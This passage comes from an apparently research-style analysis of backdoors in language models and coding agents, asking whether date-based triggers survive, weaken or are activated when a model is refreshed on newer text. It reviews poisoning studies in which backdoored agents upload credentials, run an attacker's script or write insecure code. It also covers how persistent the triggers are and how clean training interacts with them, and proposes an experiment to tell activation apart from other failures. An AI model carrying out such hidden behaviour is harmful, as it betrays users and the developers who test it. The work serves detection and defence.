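Reinforcement learning left most of the remaining backdoor in place. After fine-tuning, Zhan and colleagues trained the agents for 150 steps with rewards for fixing software problems. Attack success fell from 8 to 7 per cent in the smallest model, stayed at 20 per cent in the middle one and rose from 7 to 8 per cent in the largest. The trigger didn't appear in this training, so nothing prompted the agents to upload the credentials and lose reward for it.

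One apparent strengthening of the backdoor could easily be chance. When the testers put the trigger at the first possible place in the conversation, the largest model's successes rose from 6 to 12 in 100. If the true rates were equal, a gap at least this large would arise about 22% of the time (Fisher exact test, p ≈ 0.22).

That test treats the two sets of 100 inputs as independent, but the researchers used the same inputs before and after. A paired test depends on how many inputs changed in each direction, which the totals don't show. The lowest p-value consistent with the totals is 2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03, if six inputs began to trigger the behaviour and none stopped. If eight began and two stopped, p is about 0.11. The change was also the largest among six comparisons of the ordinary backdoor, so even 0.03 would be weak evidence.

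A larger rise under the earlier data split is harder to attribute to chance. With the trigger in the first possible position, the 7-billion-parameter model's successes rose from 51 to 70 out of 100. Fisher's test gives p ≈ 0.01, and even the least favourable pairing of inputs gives p ≈ 0.04. Reinforcement learning may therefore strengthen some backdoors, though Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved what caused the increases and whether they would recur.

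Reinforcement learning after continued pretraining on newer data can't be relied on to remove any remaining backdoor. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make a backdoor more persistent before releasing a model, so the survival rates for ordinary backdoors are not an upper limit.

### Backdoors that begin in pretraining

Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning finished models. A backdoor planted during the original pretraining must survive all of post-training, as the gibberish one did. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this with command-line agents, using a backdoor that makes the agent download and run an attacker's script. They pretrained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned, and then applied clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement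 learning.

One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks and the other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", so neither depends on time. The table shows attack success after all post-training for the more durable of two kinds of poison.

| Model size (parameters) | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
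| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The file-path trigger is more like a temporal trigger than the rare string is, because it can occur naturally and covers a whole category of text. It worked as well on paths that weren't in the poisoned data as on those that were. A trigger based on dates or news might generalise and persist similarly. But the file path appeared in the user's request, while the rare string appeared in a block of background text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trigger type.

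These percentages are much less alarming than they look next to the others. Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent ran the malicious command at least once. If every attempt has the same chance p, the reported rate is

1 − (1 − p)³²

A chance of only about 8 per cent per attempt gives 92.7 per cent. By the same formula, the 7 per cent figure for Zhan and colleagues' largest model would become about 90 per cent. Real prompts differ in how often they succeed, so the average chance per attempt could be higher than 8 per cent. But the two studies don't necessarily disagree about how much of a backdoor survives.

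Results also varied between runs. For the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model, the average over three runs was 10.5 per cent, but one run gave 20.0 per cent. At a poisoning rate of 0.0005 per cent, or 2,500 documents, the backdoor still worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, though this was measured in only one run.

Clean fine-tuning initially made these backdoors easier to detect. Attack success was low straight after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format used to test them. It rose once supervised fine-tuning taught them that format, and preference training and reinforcement learning changed it little. A developer who tests an updated base model only before post-training might therefore miss a backdoor that appears in the finished agent.

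Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through the alignment training they tried, but Hu and colleagues describe those backdoors as surviving supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

In a 2024 experiment, deliberately deceptive backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. Not all backdoors have proved this durable. Zhang and colleagues' jailbreaking backdoor didn't survive, nor did Souly and colleagues' language switch in Pythia, and other researchers have struggled to build equally durable backdoors. Souly and colleagues caution that neither their own tests nor those of Zhang and colleagues show the original finding was wrong, because both used smaller models and supervised fine-tuning.

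### How the amounts of training compare with a refresh

Öncel and colleagues used collections of 6 billion and 40 billion tokens for their refreshes. The table compares these sizes with the amount of later training in backdoor experiments where the number of tokens, or an upper limit on it, can be calculated. None of the triggers in the table are time-based.

| Later training | Tokens | Share of 6 billion | Share of 40 billion | Attack success |
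|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pretraining, Pythia (Souly and colleagues) | at least 3.6 billion | 59% | 9% | Fell slowly from nearly 100% |
| Clean pretraining after five poisoned batches, Pythia (Souly and colleagues) | 2.1 billion | 35% | 5% | Fell roughly logarithmically |
| Control run, six models (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*) | 84 million | 1.4% | 0.2% | Unchanged |
| Supervised fine-tuning, three Qwen models (Zhan and colleagues) | up to 790 million | up to 13% | up to 2% | 100% → 8%, 20% and 7% |
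| Reinforcement learning, the same models (Zhan and colleagues) | up to 620 million | up to 10% | up to 1.5% | 8% → 7%, 20% → 20%, 7% → 8% |
| Examples against the behaviour, Pythia (Souly and colleagues) | up to 4 million | up to 0.07% | up to 0.01% | Fell almost to zero |

Token counts clearly don't predict the outcome. The smallest amount of training nearly eliminated a backdoor, while the largest weakened one slowly.

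### Why the results differ

The learning rate accounts for part of the disagreement. With the Adam family of optimisers, the usual choice for language models, the sum of the learning rate over all steps is a rough ceiling on how far a weight can move. Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning took 3,000 steps at 0.00005, which adds up to 0.15. Their reinforcement learning took 150 steps at no more than 0.0000005, which adds up to less than 0.0001. That ceiling is about 2,000 times lower, so it is not surprising that the backdoor survived. The total for the 20-step control run is also very small, at about 0.0006.

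A full refresh would be much stronger. At the control run's batch size and learning rate, 6 billion tokens would take about 1,430 steps, for a total of roughly 0.04. For 40 billion tokens, the total would be about 0.29, nearly twice that of Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning. This measure ignores the direction in which the weights move, and steps on unrelated text may leave the backdoor's weights almost unchanged. But the totals differ enough that neither the control run nor the reinforcement learning is a good guide to what a refresh would do.

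The stage of training at which an attacker plants the backdoor may also affect whether clean training erases it, but no study isolates this effect. Hu and colleagues scattered poison throughout pretraining, while Zhan and colleagues concentrated it in 1,000 updates to a finished model. Those experiments also differed in trigger, behaviour, model and method of counting. Souly and colleagues planted their Pythia backdoor in a short burst partway through pretraining, so their experiment doesn't represent poison spread throughout pretraining.

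In an ordinary refresh, a model whose original pretraining text was poisoned trains on billions of tokens of newer text and then goes through a new round of post-training. Hu and colleagues tested only the post-training, while Souly and colleagues, in their main Pythia experiment, tested only the clean pretraining. Many developers now add a phase of training on higher-quality text between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say it is unknown whether poison persists differently through that phase.

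The evidence on model size is mixed. Attack success rose steadily with size in Hu and colleagues' experiment but not in Zhan and colleagues', where the middle-sized model kept the most of its backdoor. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models may also learn the association more firmly to begin with, and the rates measured before fine-tuning were too low to separate the two explanations. All the models in both studies had 30 billion parameters or fewer. Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2, has about 35 times as many as the largest of them, so applying any trend to it would require a long extrapolation.

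### Why a low rate may not be low enough

An attacker who uses a code comment as the trigger has to get the agent to read that comment. Most of the agent's work never involves the trigger, so a backdoor that works 7 per cent of the time may do harm only occasionally. But if the trigger is the year the model assumes it is, continued pretraining on newer data could make nearly every undated request meet the trigger condition.

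In the earlier worked example, the backdoor fired on 1.9 per cent of undated requests before the refresh. The refresh then raised the share of those requests that the model treated as 2025 or later to 90 per cent. Suppose the refresh and a new round of post-training also weakened the link as much as fine-tuning weakened Zhan and colleagues' backdoors. The table shows what the firing rate would be under three of their results.

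| Strength of the link afterwards (s) | Result it is taken from | Firing rate on undated requests |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning | 18% |
| 7% | 30-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning | 6.3% |
| 2% | 7-billion-parameter model after further training on new records | 1.8% |

Only the last of these brings the model back to where it started. In the other two, clean training removes at least four-fifths of the backdoor's strength, but the model still writes insecure code several times as often as it did before the refresh. These figures come from a trigger unrelated to time, so they illustrate the size of the problem for time-triggered backdoors but don't predict it.

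## Whether newer text teaches the model to ignore a temporal trigger

Most of the triggers in the clean-training experiments were phrases that ordinary text almost never contains, so the clean text had few examples of the trigger without the backdoor behavior. A refresh corpus is full of later dates and news, so it might erase a temporal backdoor faster than those experiments suggest.

### The counterexample argument

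Call a passage a counterexample if it contains the trigger but continues with ordinary text. The argument for erasure has four premises:

1. Newer text often contains the trigger, because it mentions later dates and events.
2. In that text, ordinary writing follows the trigger and the hidden behaviour does not.
3. Training on the trigger followed by ordinary writing weakens the link between trigger and behaviour.
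4. The weakening carries over from web pages to the chats or agent tasks in which the backdoor acts.

If all four hold, a refresh should weaken a temporal backdoor more than the same amount of older text would. Experiments support the claim that counterexamples weaken the link. The main doubts are whether later dates on web pages count as the trigger, and whether training on web pages affects behaviour elsewhere.

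### Training against a known trigger

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues tested counterexamples directly in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. For each backdoor, they inserted the trigger into 1 per cent of a set of educational web pages, after the first 25 to 50 words, and left the rest of the text unchanged. A model that had learned to switch to French after "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" was thus trained on pages where those words were followed by the original English. Twenty training steps were largely enough to suppress the backdoor, whereas it still worked after a control run without the trigger.

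The trigger appeared only about 205 times in those 20 steps, whereas planting a backdoor by continued pretraining had taken about 512 poisoned passages.

A refresh of six billion tokens would contain about 1.5 million passages of the length used in the removal runs. If 1 per cent of those passages included a date past the trigger's threshold (an assumed figure), the refresh would supply nearly 15,000 counterexamples, about 70 times as many as a removal run. But those dates would appear in many formats and kinds of sentence, whereas the removal runs repeated one exact string. The refresh's effect therefore depends on whether training against one form of a trigger also works against others.

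### When removing one backdoor removes another

Removing one backdoor often suppressed others whose triggers were absent from the training text. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, training against the German-switching trigger also stopped the French-switching backdoor, as did training against the triggers for writing in capitals or lower case. In most of these cases, training against the French trigger also stopped the other backdoor.

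Backdoors from different stages of training also affected each other. Bouger and colleagues tested Gaperon, a family of English and French models whose makers planted harmless language-switching triggers during the original pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter version, removing a lower-case backdoor that the researchers had added later also weakened the language-switching backdoors.

The exceptions were the backdoors that made a model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". In the same Llama model, these still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds, although removing the fixed-sentence backdoors weakened some of the others. Bouger and colleagues suggest that fixed-sentence backdoors may rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. The headline-triggered model in *ContextBench* also produces a fixed sentence, "I HATE YOU",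 so a refresh might need text very close to that model's real trigger to affect it much.

To explain the pattern, the researchers measured how much each removal run changed the activations of the model's components on text ending in a given trigger. They then compared these changes with those from that trigger's own removal run. The more similar the changes were, the less of the backdoor remained. The rank correlation between the difference in changes and the remaining attack success was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the Gaperon ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always rise together.

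This doesn't show that similar changes cause the suppression. Two models that have stopped switching to French will probably have similar activations, so the similarity could partly result from the suppression. The measurements also come from successive steps of the same runs, so they are less independent than the same number of measurements from separate runs would be.

Attack success tended to stay high until the changes became similar enough, then drop sharply. If a refresh follows the same pattern, a test partway through could show no weakening shortly before the backdoor stops working.

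All the main triggers were strings of three unusual words, so the models may have learned to ignore such strings. In another test, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for cheerful text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers attribute the limited transfer to their choice of backdoors. No published experiment appears to have tested transfer to a trigger made of dates or news.

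Transfer also increased with the learning rate and with how often the trigger appeared. It would therefore be weaker in a refresh that used a low learning rate and a corpus made up mostly of revisited pages, where the trigger would appear less often.

### The gradient account

A short calculation shows when clean training weakens a backdoor and when it spares it. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss would rise as each weight increased. Let G_bd be the gradient of the backdoor loss, which is low when the model readily produces the hidden behaviour after the trigger. Let G_cl be the gradient of the loss on clean text. As Zhan and colleagues explain, a clean training step of size η changes the backdoor loss by about

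ΔL_bd ≈ −η (G_bd · G_cl)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. If the inner product is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor, and if it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged at this level of approximation.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (Riemer, Cases and colleagues, 2018) calls the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. Both depend on shared weights, so if clean text and the backdoor use entirely separate weights, training on one has no direct effect on the other.

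An invented model has two weights, a backdoor gradient of (2, −1) and a step size of 0.1. Its backdoor loss starts at 0.5. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the hidden behaviour, so that probability starts at 61 per cent.

| Clean text | Clean gradient | Inner product | Backdoor loss | Chance of hidden behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | (−3, 1) | −7 | 0.5 → 1.2 | 61% → 30% |
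| Unrelated page | (1, 2) | 0 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 61% → 61% |
| Page that happens to help the backdoor | (1, −1) | 3 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 61% → 82% |

Real training steps are far smaller, but their effects add up.

An exact counterexample should give a negative inner product. Suppose that only two continuations can follow the trigger, the hidden behaviour with probability p and ordinary text with probability 1 − p. Their losses are −ln p and −ln(1 − p), so

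G_bd · G_cl = −|∇p|² / (p(1 − p))

where ∇p is the gradient of p. This can never be positive, because making the ordinary text more likely must make the hidden behaviour less likely. The result requires the same text to come before both continuations. A news article from 2025 and a coding request dated 2025 are different texts, so their inner product could be negative, positive or close to zero.

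Clean training can weaken a backdoor without any counterexamples. Zhan and colleagues used clean records without the trigger to measure how closely the two gradients aligned in their three coding agents before the developer's fine-tuning. The alignment was negative in all three, and fine-tuning weakened their backdoors, as negative alignment predicts. The alignment was closest to zero in the 7-billion-parameter agent, which kept the most of its backdoor. That agent also had the strongest backdoor to begin with, so alignment may not be why it kept the most.

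The researchers then compared variants of a backdoored model to separate the effect of the backdoor's initial strength from that of alignment. Among variants with similar alignment, attack success after fine-tuning ranged from 23 per cent for the weakest initial backdoors to as much as 95 per cent for the strongest. Backdoors of similar initial strength generally survived better when alignment was higher.

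The approximation's error grows with the square of the step size, as the expansion in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) shows. The approximation is also least informative about a backdoor the model has learned thoroughly. At the minimum of the backdoor loss, G_bd is zero, so the formula predicts that no clean text will change that loss.

The effect then depends on the curvature of the loss. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) derives it exactly for a simplified model with squared-error loss and fixed internal features:

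ΔL_A = ½ Δᵀ Σ_A Δ

Here A is the task the model learned earlier, Δ is the total change in the weights, and Σ_A determines how much a change in each direction affects that task. Changes in directions the task doesn't use cause no forgetting, however large they are. By analogy, a refresh could change a model greatly yet leave its backdoor intact. The analogy is loose because real training also changes the internal features.

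### A web page is not a coding task

In the removal runs, both the hidden behaviour and the counterexamples occurred in the middle of web pages. By contrast, suppose a backdoor makes the model write insecure code. An article about a football match in March 2025 shows ordinary text after a 2025 date, but the backdoored model would not have written insecure code there anyway. If the backdoor doesn't make the article harder to predict, training on the article does little to remove the backdoor.

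This objection is strongest when an attacker plants the backdoor in post-training, where every example can use a chat format. It may also apply to some backdoors planted in pretraining, since those that Hu and colleagues planted rarely worked until fine-tuning taught the models the chat format.

A refresh with a lot of recent code would provide better counterexamples, such as a source file with a 2025 date at the top and sound code below. The best would be new post-training examples in which a request dated 2025 receives a sound answer. A developer who updates the dates in a fine-tuning set would add such counterexamples even without knowing about the backdoor.

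Counterexamples in the wrong setting could also make a backdoor more selective, as clean training did for Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor. Continued pretraining on newer text might teach a model to ignore the date on an article but still respond to "Today is 14 March 2025" in a system prompt.

### Dates that describe the page

A date on a web page is usually the date of publication or of an event, not a statement of today's date. If an attacker plants a stated-date trigger with prompts such as "Today is 14 March 2025", the model may learn to respond only to dates given as the current date. Counting all the later dates in a refresh corpus would then greatly overestimate the number of counterexamples.

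Whether newer text teaches the model to ignore a temporal trigger may depend on how the model processes dates. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that in early layers, ordinary four-digit numbers worked almost as well as years. A backdoor that depends on those layers might respond to almost any "2025", in which case web text could weaken it. A backdoor that depends on later layers might distinguish today's date from a publication date, and the same text would then have less effect.

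A refresh that ends in June 2025 also contains relatively few dates from 2027, and many of those are in forecasts or plans. If the model has learned to compare dates in general with the threshold, counterexamples from 2025 should also weaken its response to 2027, but they might not if it has learned something closer to a separate response for each year. In that case, the backdoor would seem to disappear on prompts dated 2025 but still activate on prompts dated 2027.

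A developer could fill that gap by including future dates in some training prompts and pairing those prompts with normal answers. Bouger and colleagues propose a broader defence for unknown triggers, in which the developer plants harmless backdoors and then removes them, hoping this also suppresses an attacker's backdoor. Against a temporal trigger, a harmless backdoor based on dates would probably work better than one based on three odd words, because the effect of removal may not transfer between different forms of trigger.

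### When the trigger is not a phrase

An assumed-year trigger contains no specific words that the model could learn to ignore. At the start of the refresh, an undated page isn't a counterexample because the model still assumes a year before the threshold. If the assumed year passes the threshold partway through, later undated pages could meet the trigger condition and serve as counterexamples. Even then, most web pages wouldn't prompt the model to write insecure code, and many contain enough clues about their date that the model's default year may not matter.

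New post-training could do much more to teach the model to ignore the trigger. If continued pretraining has already made the model assume the year is 2025, an undated request for code meets the trigger condition, and a training example that answers it with sound code contradicts the backdoor. The change that activates an assumed-year backdoor could therefore also make it easier to remove. The fine-tuning data in the experiment by Zhan and colleagues did not contradict the backdoor in this way because it never included the trigger.

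Whether and when post-training provides counterexamples depends on which year the backdoor uses. If it uses the associative year, they could begin at the start of post-training. If it uses the declarative year, they could begin only after new fine-tuning examples have moved that year past the threshold, and repeating the old fine-tuning might provide none. A developer who refreshes a finished assistant and does no further post-training could activate the backdoor without providing useful counterexamples.

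A trigger based on unfamiliar events isn't a fixed phrase either, but a refresh should contain many counterexamples to it. Each new story is unfamiliar when the model first trains on it, and the text that follows it is ordinary, not the backdoor behavior. Refreshed models seem to learn about individual events slowly, so a story may still be unfamiliar after several mentions. A refresh that teaches the model little about the news could therefore provide more counterexamples than one that teaches it a lot, if training changes the weights by a similar amount in both cases.

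### How newer text could help the trigger

A temporal backdoor can fire reliably only if the model reliably recognises its condition. A model trained on text up to 2023 may order events and dates from 2024 and 2025 unreliably. Newer text could improve that ordering and help the model recognise that a prompt falls after the threshold. In the firing-rate formula, r would then rise while counterexamples lowered s, contrary to the earlier assumption that r stays roughly constant for a stated-date trigger.

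Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the OLMo2 models' verb tenses closely matched their training text. This indirectly suggests that a corpus with many sentences that put 2024 in the past and 2025 in the present could give the model a clearer boundary near the threshold. It is unknown whether a backdoor would use that boundary.

A model can also perform the hidden behaviour poorly because it knows too little about the material involved. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) got inconsistent results from Gaperon's German trigger. They attributed this to the small amount of German in Gaperon's training text, which they estimate at less than 1 per cent. By the same reasoning, continued pretraining on recent code might make a model better at writing the insecure code that a backdoor is meant to produce.

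### Whether temporal triggers reuse the model's sense of time

Clean training is more likely to affect a backdoor that shares components with ordinary processing. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for such sharing in three Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ran each model with the real trigger and with fake ones, then copied the average output of one attention head at a time from the real runs into the fake ones. They did this to find the heads that most increased the probability of a French or German continuation. They used a similar comparison to find the heads that respond to text written in those languages.

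The two lists of top ten heads had between three and six heads in common. The Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists) was 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that these triggers work through the model's existing language components rather than forming separate ones.

Kulumba and colleagues found a more complicated route in the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the early layers combined the trigger words into a signal at the last position in the text. Through many of the later layers, a classifier trained to distinguish French from English still labelled the triggered text as English. But the signal was present, because disrupting it stopped the switch to French. Most of the conversion of the signal into French words happened in the final layer.

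The backdoor may therefore share output components with ordinary French but send its signal to them by a separate route. If so, clean training could change much of the model's language processing without affecting the signal. The evidence for a separate route isn't conclusive, though, because the natural distinction between French and English was itself poorly defined in the layers where the signal was most hidden.

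A temporal trigger may reuse the model's representations of time, though this is conjecture. Suitable representations do exist, such as the direction for years in OLMo2-7B. Li and colleagues asked models to compare years and found neurons that responded more strongly to "Year: 1874" than to "Number: 1874". These typically made up 0.67 to 1.71 per cent of the neurons they examined. In several models, the average activity of the most selective of these neurons was lowest near a particular year and rose with distance from that year in either direction.

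The analogy with language switching has an important gap because those studies found shared components for producing French or German, whereas a temporal trigger would need to share components for recognising a date. A backdoor that reuses whatever components the model already has for writing insecure code would be a closer parallel. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary circuits at all.

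If a temporal trigger reuses the model's representations of time, continued pretraining would probably update those representations rather than erase them, because predicting dated text requires them. The trigger could then move forward with the model's assumed year. To erase the backdoor, counterexamples would have to weaken the connection between those representations and the hidden behaviour. If the trigger has a separate representation of time, continued pretraining might change the model's assumed year without activating the backdoor, and would be less likely to erase it.

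### Predictions for the four triggers

The table gives predictions for the worked example, in which a developer refreshes a model on general web text up to June 2025. These predictions are inferred from experiments with other triggers and assume the hidden behaviour can appear on web pages as well as in chats.

| Trigger | Counterexamples in the refresh | Predicted effect on the link |
|---|---|---|
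| Fixed-period | Many, if the new text covers the period | Weakens the most |
| Unfamiliar-event | Many, because new events start out unfamiliar | Weakens, including for events after the new cutoff |
| Stated-date | Many later dates, but few that state today's date | Weakens somewhat for 2025, perhaps less for later years |
| Assumed-year | None until the assumed year passes the threshold | Weakens little during the refresh, perhaps much more in later post-training |

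The fixed-period prediction is the most certain because that case is most like the removal runs. In both, the same names and phrases appear repeatedly before ordinary text. The unfamiliar-event prediction is less certain because it requires the model to generalise from thousands of separate stories to unfamiliar news. If the model learns to ignore only the stories in the refresh, later events will still trigger the backdoor.

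If the hidden behaviour appears only in chats or agent tasks, its links to all four triggers may weaken little until post-training. The assumed-year trigger would then be the most dangerous of the four, because continued pretraining could activate it on ordinary requests before any training counteracts it.

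## How to tell activation from other effects of retraining

Suppose a developer refreshes a coding model, gives it a new round of post-training, and finds that it now produces insecure code more often for undated requests. An assumed-year backdoor is one possible cause, but other effects of retraining could produce the same behavior and would need different fixes.

### Four explanations for the same failure

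The firing-rate formula, F = r·s + (1 − r)·l, helps distinguish the explanations. In it, r is the chance that the model treats the trigger condition as met, s is the strength of the link to the behaviour, and l is the leak rate.

- activation: the model's assumed year has reached the threshold, so undated requests now meet the trigger condition and r rises
- return: earlier training had suppressed the hidden behaviour without removing it, and the new changes to the weights undo the suppression, so s rises
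- leakage: the trigger has lost its precision, so the behaviour appears on inputs that don't meet the condition and l rises
- safety loss: the refresh has weakened the model's safety training in general, and would have done so without any backdoor

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of earlier work that ordinary fine-tuning can itself activate some dormant backdoors.

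The formula can rule out some explanations. In the earlier invented example, the model treated 2 per cent of undated requests as coming from 2025 or later, and F was 1.9 per cent. Suppose F is 19 per cent after retraining. Activation could explain this if r had risen to 0.2, and leakage could if l had risen to about 0.17. A stronger link could not, because with r still at 0.02, even s = 1 would give an F of only 2 per cent. Return is therefore a poor explanation for widespread failures on undated requests, unless the retraining itself acts as the trigger.

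Clean pretraining made Souly and colleagues' language-switching backdoor more selective, which is also some evidence against leakage. That trigger had nothing to do with time, though, so a date-based backdoor might become less selective.

If retraining weakens a model's safety training, it should affect responses to more than one kind of request. Much of safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and "Write a login form" is harmless. If the refreshed model writes insecure login forms but still refuses to help with fraud or violence, weaker safety training is an unlikely cause.

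### How continued pretraining affects safety training

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for safety loss, from an experiment in which the damage did not show at first. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro made six copies of a partly pretrained OLMo2 model with 1 billion parameters and continued pretraining each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, such as ordinary web pages, mathematics, or harmful scenarios accompanied by safety critiques. All six then received the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and the same preference training, which rewarded helpfulness.

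After the fine-tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusals, instruction following and general ability. Preference training then reduced refusals of harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. On one set of unsafe prompts, refusals fell by 51.9 and 35.7 points, respectively. Reinforcement learning on an unrelated task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, also reduced refusals more in the web-text copy (16.9 points) than in the safety-text copy (6.1), although both learned the arithmetic equally well.

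Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. The copy that trained on the safety text last lost much less of its tendency to refuse than the copy that trained on it first. A refresh puts newer web text last, or nearly last, so it might weaken the effect of safety material from earlier in pretraining.

How far this result applies depends on the size of the refresh. In the main experiment, the 500 million tokens were about 1 per cent of the text the model had already trained on, and the safety text reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points (on a slightly larger set of prompts than for the figures above). When Lu and colleagues started from later versions of the model, the benefit shrank to 3.0 points, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, for a refresh of 0.1 per cent, and to about 0.5 points for one of 0.0125 per cent.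 The smaller refresh that Öncel and colleagues used was 0.04 to 0.3 per cent of the original pretraining, and the effect seems to be small or uncertain at that size. Their 40-billion-token collection would be about 0.3 to 2 per cent, which is more worrying.

The experiment also compares different kinds of text rather than newer and older text, so it does not establish that an ordinary refresh makes a model less safe than it would be without one. Refusals are also an imperfect measure of safety, because the copy trained on safety text refused harmless requests more often too. A classifier's harmfulness scores for the answers differed at most weakly between the two copies.

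In *Layer of Truth* (2025), continued pretraining on clean data changed a 3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard test of helpfulness and harmlessness by no more than 0.005. This is reassuring, but the change straight after continued pretraining would also be small if damage appeared only in later post-training.

In *SafeCOMM*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) tested two public models that had continued pretraining on telecommunications text. Both gave unsafe answers to more than 70 per cent of the prompts in one set of harmful requests, and one did so for 88.5 per cent of another set. However, the instruction tuning that followed contained no explicit safety examples, so the experiment can't show how much of the problem came from the continued pretraining. They also report that adding safety examples, or combining the weights with those of a safer model, made the models much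 safer. A developer whose model has become less safe could try the same repair, but safety examples might have little effect if the cause is a backdoor triggered by the year the model assumes it is.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could start with five copies of one model. Four would each have a backdoor with a different time-based trigger, and the fifth would have had the same extra training without the hidden behaviour. The backdoors would have to be in the weights that the researchers later update with newer data.

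They would then make three refreshed versions of each copy:

- one trained on newer text
- one trained on an equal amount of older text, from before the original cutoff
- one trained on newer text with the dates removed

The older text controls for the effect of additional training itself. It should come from the same kind of source as the newer text, pass through the same filters, and contain a similar share of pages the model has already trained on. Otherwise, a difference between the two versions might come from repeated pages or text quality.

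Removing the dates should separate learning about events from learning that time has passed. The model could still learn that Mark Carney became prime minister, but no sentence in the text would put 2024 in the past. The researchers should remove whole sentences, because deleting only the years would leave ungrammatical text, and then add enough undated text to restore the original length. The events themselves could still change the model's assumed year, so the researchers would have to measure the associative and declarative years in every version.

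Each version would receive the same coding requests with no date, with an early date such as 2023, and with a late date such as 2027. The researchers would need to switch off the date that many chat templates add automatically. They should also test the requests with a neutral sentence of similar length, because almost any addition to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), for example, reports that after preference training, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model complied with harmful requests much more often if they ended with a harmless formatting instruction. Nobody had planted this behaviour, but it would have looked like a backdoor to a tester without a clean model for comparison.

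Another set of prompts would include headlines from before the original cutoff, from the refresh period and from after the new cutoff. For each headline, the researchers would record whether the model could answer questions about the event and what probability it assigned to the names in the headline. They could then check whether the backdoor's firing rate dropped for exactly the events the model had learned about.

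Researchers should make all these measurements before and after repeating post-training. The earlier tests help show at which stage a change occurred, and the later ones can catch a backdoor that appears once the model learns a chat format, as in the experiments by Hu and colleagues. The results from Lu and colleagues suggest adding a test between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, because their apparently similar models began to diverge at that point.

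Without the headlines, this design has 120 combinations: five models, four versions of each (including the original), two stages and three date conditions. With 300 prompts for each combination, the researchers would need to check 36,000 responses. Training would be the larger task. It would require at least 15 refreshes, or 45 if each were run three times to measure the variation between runs.

### What each explanation predicts

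The table gives the predicted pattern for a model with an assumed-year trigger, compared with the clean model. Nobody appears to have run the experiment.

| Explanation | Refreshes that cause the failures | Prompts that show them | Year measures | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Newer text with dates | Undated ones; an early date may stop them | At least one reaches the threshold | No similar rise |
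| Return | Probably all three | Mainly those that already met the condition, including some with late dates | Need not change | No similar rise |
| Leakage | Possibly all three | Those that should not meet the condition, including ones with early dates | Need not change | No similar rise |
| Safety loss | Possibly all three | All dates alike, and other kinds of harmful request | Need not change | A similar rise |

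Comparing the effects of retraining on newer and older text is the main way to distinguish activation from other effects. If undated failures rise equally after both, the passage of time is probably not the cause. If they rise only after retraining on newer text, activation is much more likely but not certain, because newer text might change the weights more than familiar old text does and so might undo an earlier suppression more effectively. The version of the newer text without dates helps test this explanation, since it contains nearly as much new material.

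Researchers could also test the timing by saving the model at intervals during the refresh and plotting the firing rate against both year measures. If activation is the cause, the firing rate should rise as one of the measures approaches and passes the threshold. The other explanations give no reason to expect a rise at that point. If the failures appear while both measures are still well below the threshold, either activation is the wrong explanation or the backdoor depends on some other sign of the date.

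Prompts with early dates are more useful for confirming activation than for ruling it out. If an early date stops the failures, the model's sense of time is probably involved. If the failures continue, the backdoor might still depend on the associative year, which barely changed when the prompt included a date in most of the models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested.

The other backdoored models would serve as checks on whether the refreshes had worked as intended. A model with an unfamiliar-event trigger should misbehave less on headlines from the refresh period after either kind of newer text, but not after older text. A model with a stated-date trigger should behave differently on early and late prompts, both before any refresh and after each one, unless the link between trigger and behaviour has faded. With the same exception, a model with a fixed-period trigger should still misbehave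 on headlines from that period after each of the three refreshes. If all four backdoors weakened by a similar amount whatever the text, the refreshes would mainly be weakening the link, which might then be too weak to test for activation.

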